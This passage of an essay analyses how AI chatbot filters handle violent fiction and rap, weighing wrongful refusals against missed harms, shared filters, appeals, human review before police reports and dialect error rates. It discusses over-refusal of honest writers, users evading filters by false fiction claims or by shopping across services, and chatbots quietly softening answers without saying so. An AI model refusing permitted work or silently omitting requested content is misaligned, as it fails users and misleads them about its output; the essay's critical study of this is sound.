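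Police can investigate a report and find nothing, so a company needs less certainty to call them than a court needs to convict. It shouldn't wait until it is 91% sure, and after the Tumbler Ridge shooting few people would want it to. William Paley, a clergyman and philosopher, objected in 1785 that Blackstone's maxim neglected public safety. He suggested that a man hanged by mistake might think of himself as dying for his country. Few innocent men would accept that, but Paley was right that guilty people who escape may hurt someone else.

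Taken literally, the precautionary argument also justifies reporting people who are almost certainly innocent. If failing to report a future killer is 999 times as bad as sending the police to an innocent person's house, then under the formula the company should report anyone with more than a 0.1% chance of being a killer. Near that threshold, the police would visit 999 innocent people for each dangerous one. They would soon stop treating the reports as urgent, and each report would then prevent less harm. How bad each kind of mistake is therefore depends partly on how often the company reports people.

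Wrongful reports can also silence people who were never reported, because they fear punishment. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and it was the reason for the recklessness requirement in *Counterman*. There is some evidence that it happens online. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of government surveillance in June 2013, even though reading the articles was legal.

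If every wrongful refusal deterred one more honest writer from asking, the filter's break-even point would double to 111 to 1. Refusals probably deter fewer people than that, because they are more annoying than frightening. A police visit scares people, and news of it spreads. It may silence crime writers, as well as people with violent thoughts who might have accepted help if they had felt able to mention them.

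Both arguments are easy to abuse because nobody can count the novels that free-expression campaigners say went unwritten or the attacks that safety campaigners say might have happened. Precaution is most convincing where the harm is irreversible and the restriction takes little from the work, as with a weapon's measurements in a song. It is much less convincing for a villain's speech, where restriction has only a speculative benefit and removes the point of the scene.

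### The same mistake for everyone

Judges don't all make the same mistakes about rap lyrics, but a chatbot can repeat a mistake in every conversation where the same kind of request comes up. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) summarises the objection that it is unfair for the same people to suffer the same errors everywhere, even if a system is highly accurate overall. Critics first raised this objection about software that screens job applicants and borrowers. Every company's chatbot may refuse a songwriter who writes in African American English if the companies all trained their filters on similar data.

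In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think the objection is overstated. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will be unemployed whether the employers share one algorithm or use 90 different ones. But Hedden and Raghavan concede that this reply fails if each employer hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. Chatbots are in that situation, since writing a verse for one user doesn't leave fewer verses for others.

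Filters that make the same mistakes can shut out far more honest writers than filters whose mistakes are independent. Suppose that three companies use the filter from the example and that every user tries all three. If the filters make the same mistakes, all three refuse the same 49,950 honest writers. If their mistakes are independent, all three refuse only about 125, or one in 8,000.

Variety among filters also helps dishonest users. Each filter misses a tenth of harmful requests, so someone who tries three independent filters has a 27% chance of getting past at least one, and the number of missed harms rises from 100 to 271. If a missed harm counts as 50 times as bad as a refusal, variety is still far better: the weighted total of mistakes is about 13,700, compared with 54,950 without it. If the harm is thousands of times worse than a refusal, variety is much worse, because anyone can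 get whatever the most lenient company allows. So companies should agree on strict limits for weapons that could kill many people, but it is healthy for them to disagree about gore.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that, in a model of hiring, two employers can end up with worse staff overall if they share an algorithm, even one that is more accurate than either employer's own. This happens because independent judgements bring in more information. The result doesn't transfer directly to fiction, but it is a reason for caution about having every company adopt the same filter for violent stories, even the most accurate one.

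Hedden and Raghavan point out one advantage of uniformity, which is that a single algorithm may make bias easier to find and remove. If a company discovers that its model mistakes drill lyrics for threats, it can retrain the model and correct the error for everyone. No one can retrain all the judges in America, and a defendant whose judge misunderstands rap may wait years for an appeal. But the company has to discover the error first, and writers whose requests it refused seldom report it.

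### Reasons and appeals

The easiest remedy is to explain the refusal. A writer who learns that a chatbot left out the dosage can look it up, and one who learns that the company doesn't offer explicit scenes can use another service. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people minded a refusal less if it came with an explanation, but many of the refusals that Li and colleagues studied didn't include one.

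Explanations can also teach people how to get round a rule, as the Raines' lawyers say ChatGPT taught Adam. The risk comes from telling users which claim would change the answer. "I can only discuss that for fiction" encourages them to say falsely that they are writing fiction. "I can't give a method, but I can write the scene without one" doesn't reveal a way round the rule, because no claim about a character would change that answer.

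A right of appeal is harder to design. If human reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 50,850 blocked requests in the example, they would need more than 4,200 hours, or about two years' work for one person, and few novelists would wait for a reviewer's decision. Human appeals are worth the money for lasting decisions, such as when a company bans an account or a platform removes a song, as Meta did with the Chinx (OS) track.

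A second model could check each refusal immediately. If it cleared 80% of the honest requests and 10% of the harmful ones, wrongful refusals would fall from 49,950 to 9,990, and the filter would still stop 810 harms. The filter would then break even if one harm were as bad as about 12 wrongful refusals. However, the second model would have to make different mistakes from the first, and the check should be automatic. If users had to ask for it, confident people would benefit most, and a teenager who felt accused would probably close the window.

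### A human reader before the police

Suppose software flags 1,000 conversations as possible plans for violence, and 20 of the users are dangerous. Human reviewers recognise 18 of these and clear 95% of the other 980. The company then reports 67 people to the police, 18 of them dangerous and 49 harmless. Without the reviewers, it would have to ignore all the alerts or report all 1,000 users, including the 980 harmless ones.

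Reviewers still miss two dangerous people, and OpenAI's decision about the Tumbler Ridge account shows that this mistake happens in practice. Besides reporting or ignoring someone, reviewers can look for a second account, ask a colleague who knows the genre, or pass a doubtful case to a specialist. A company that skipped this review would treat novelists the way school monitoring software has treated teenagers who joked.

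Human review takes away some of users' privacy, including that of users who have done nothing wrong. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have proposed a class action. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, because outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. Even when a company is open about review, it can discourage people from writing about things they wouldn't show a stranger. A company can limit the harm from safety review by having staff read only what software has flagged and by telling users clearly that this may happen.

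### Error rates by genre and dialect

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one genre. Suppose a tenth of the million requests are for rap, with the same share of harmful requests as the rest, and the filter wrongly blocks 15% of honest rap requests but only 3.9% of other honest requests. The overall rate is still 5%. For rap, though, the filter stops 90 harms and wrongly blocks 14,985 requests, so it is worth using only if a missed harm is more than 166.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. For everything else, the threshold is about 43 times. If the company considers a missed harm 50 times as bad, it should keep the filter for most fiction and turn it off for rap until it works better, but it can't know this unless it counts errors separately for each genre.

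Nobody sues over wrongful refusals, but they are much easier to count than missed harms. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 blocked requests would contain about 982 honest ones, which readers who know the genre could identify in a few days. Only about one allowed request in 9,500 is harmful, so a sample of 10,000 allowed requests might turn up a single case. A company that publishes nothing about its wrongful refusals therefore can't claim that they are too hard to measure.

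A company can test how its filter handles dialect by submitting the same scene in standard English and in African American English and comparing the results. Speakers of the dialect should write the second version, because a clumsy imitation wouldn't show how the filter treats the real dialect. To test genres, the company could use published songs and stories that specialists agree are harmless. It could also include real threats written in the same style, since otherwise a filter that let everything through would get a perfect score.

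Companies could lower their published refusal rate without helping anyone, by quietly softening scenes instead of refusing to write them. The published count should include answers that leave out something the user asked for, and record whether the chatbot said so. Outsiders should also be able to check a sample of the answers, with users' permission and their names removed.

A company's lawyers may advise against publishing any of this. The states already argue that OpenAI should have known about the dangers of its products, and a table of missed harms would prove that it did. But they also accuse OpenAI of claiming too much, which is harder to argue against a company that has published its own failures. Figures for wrongful refusals carry much less legal risk, so a cautious company could publish those first.
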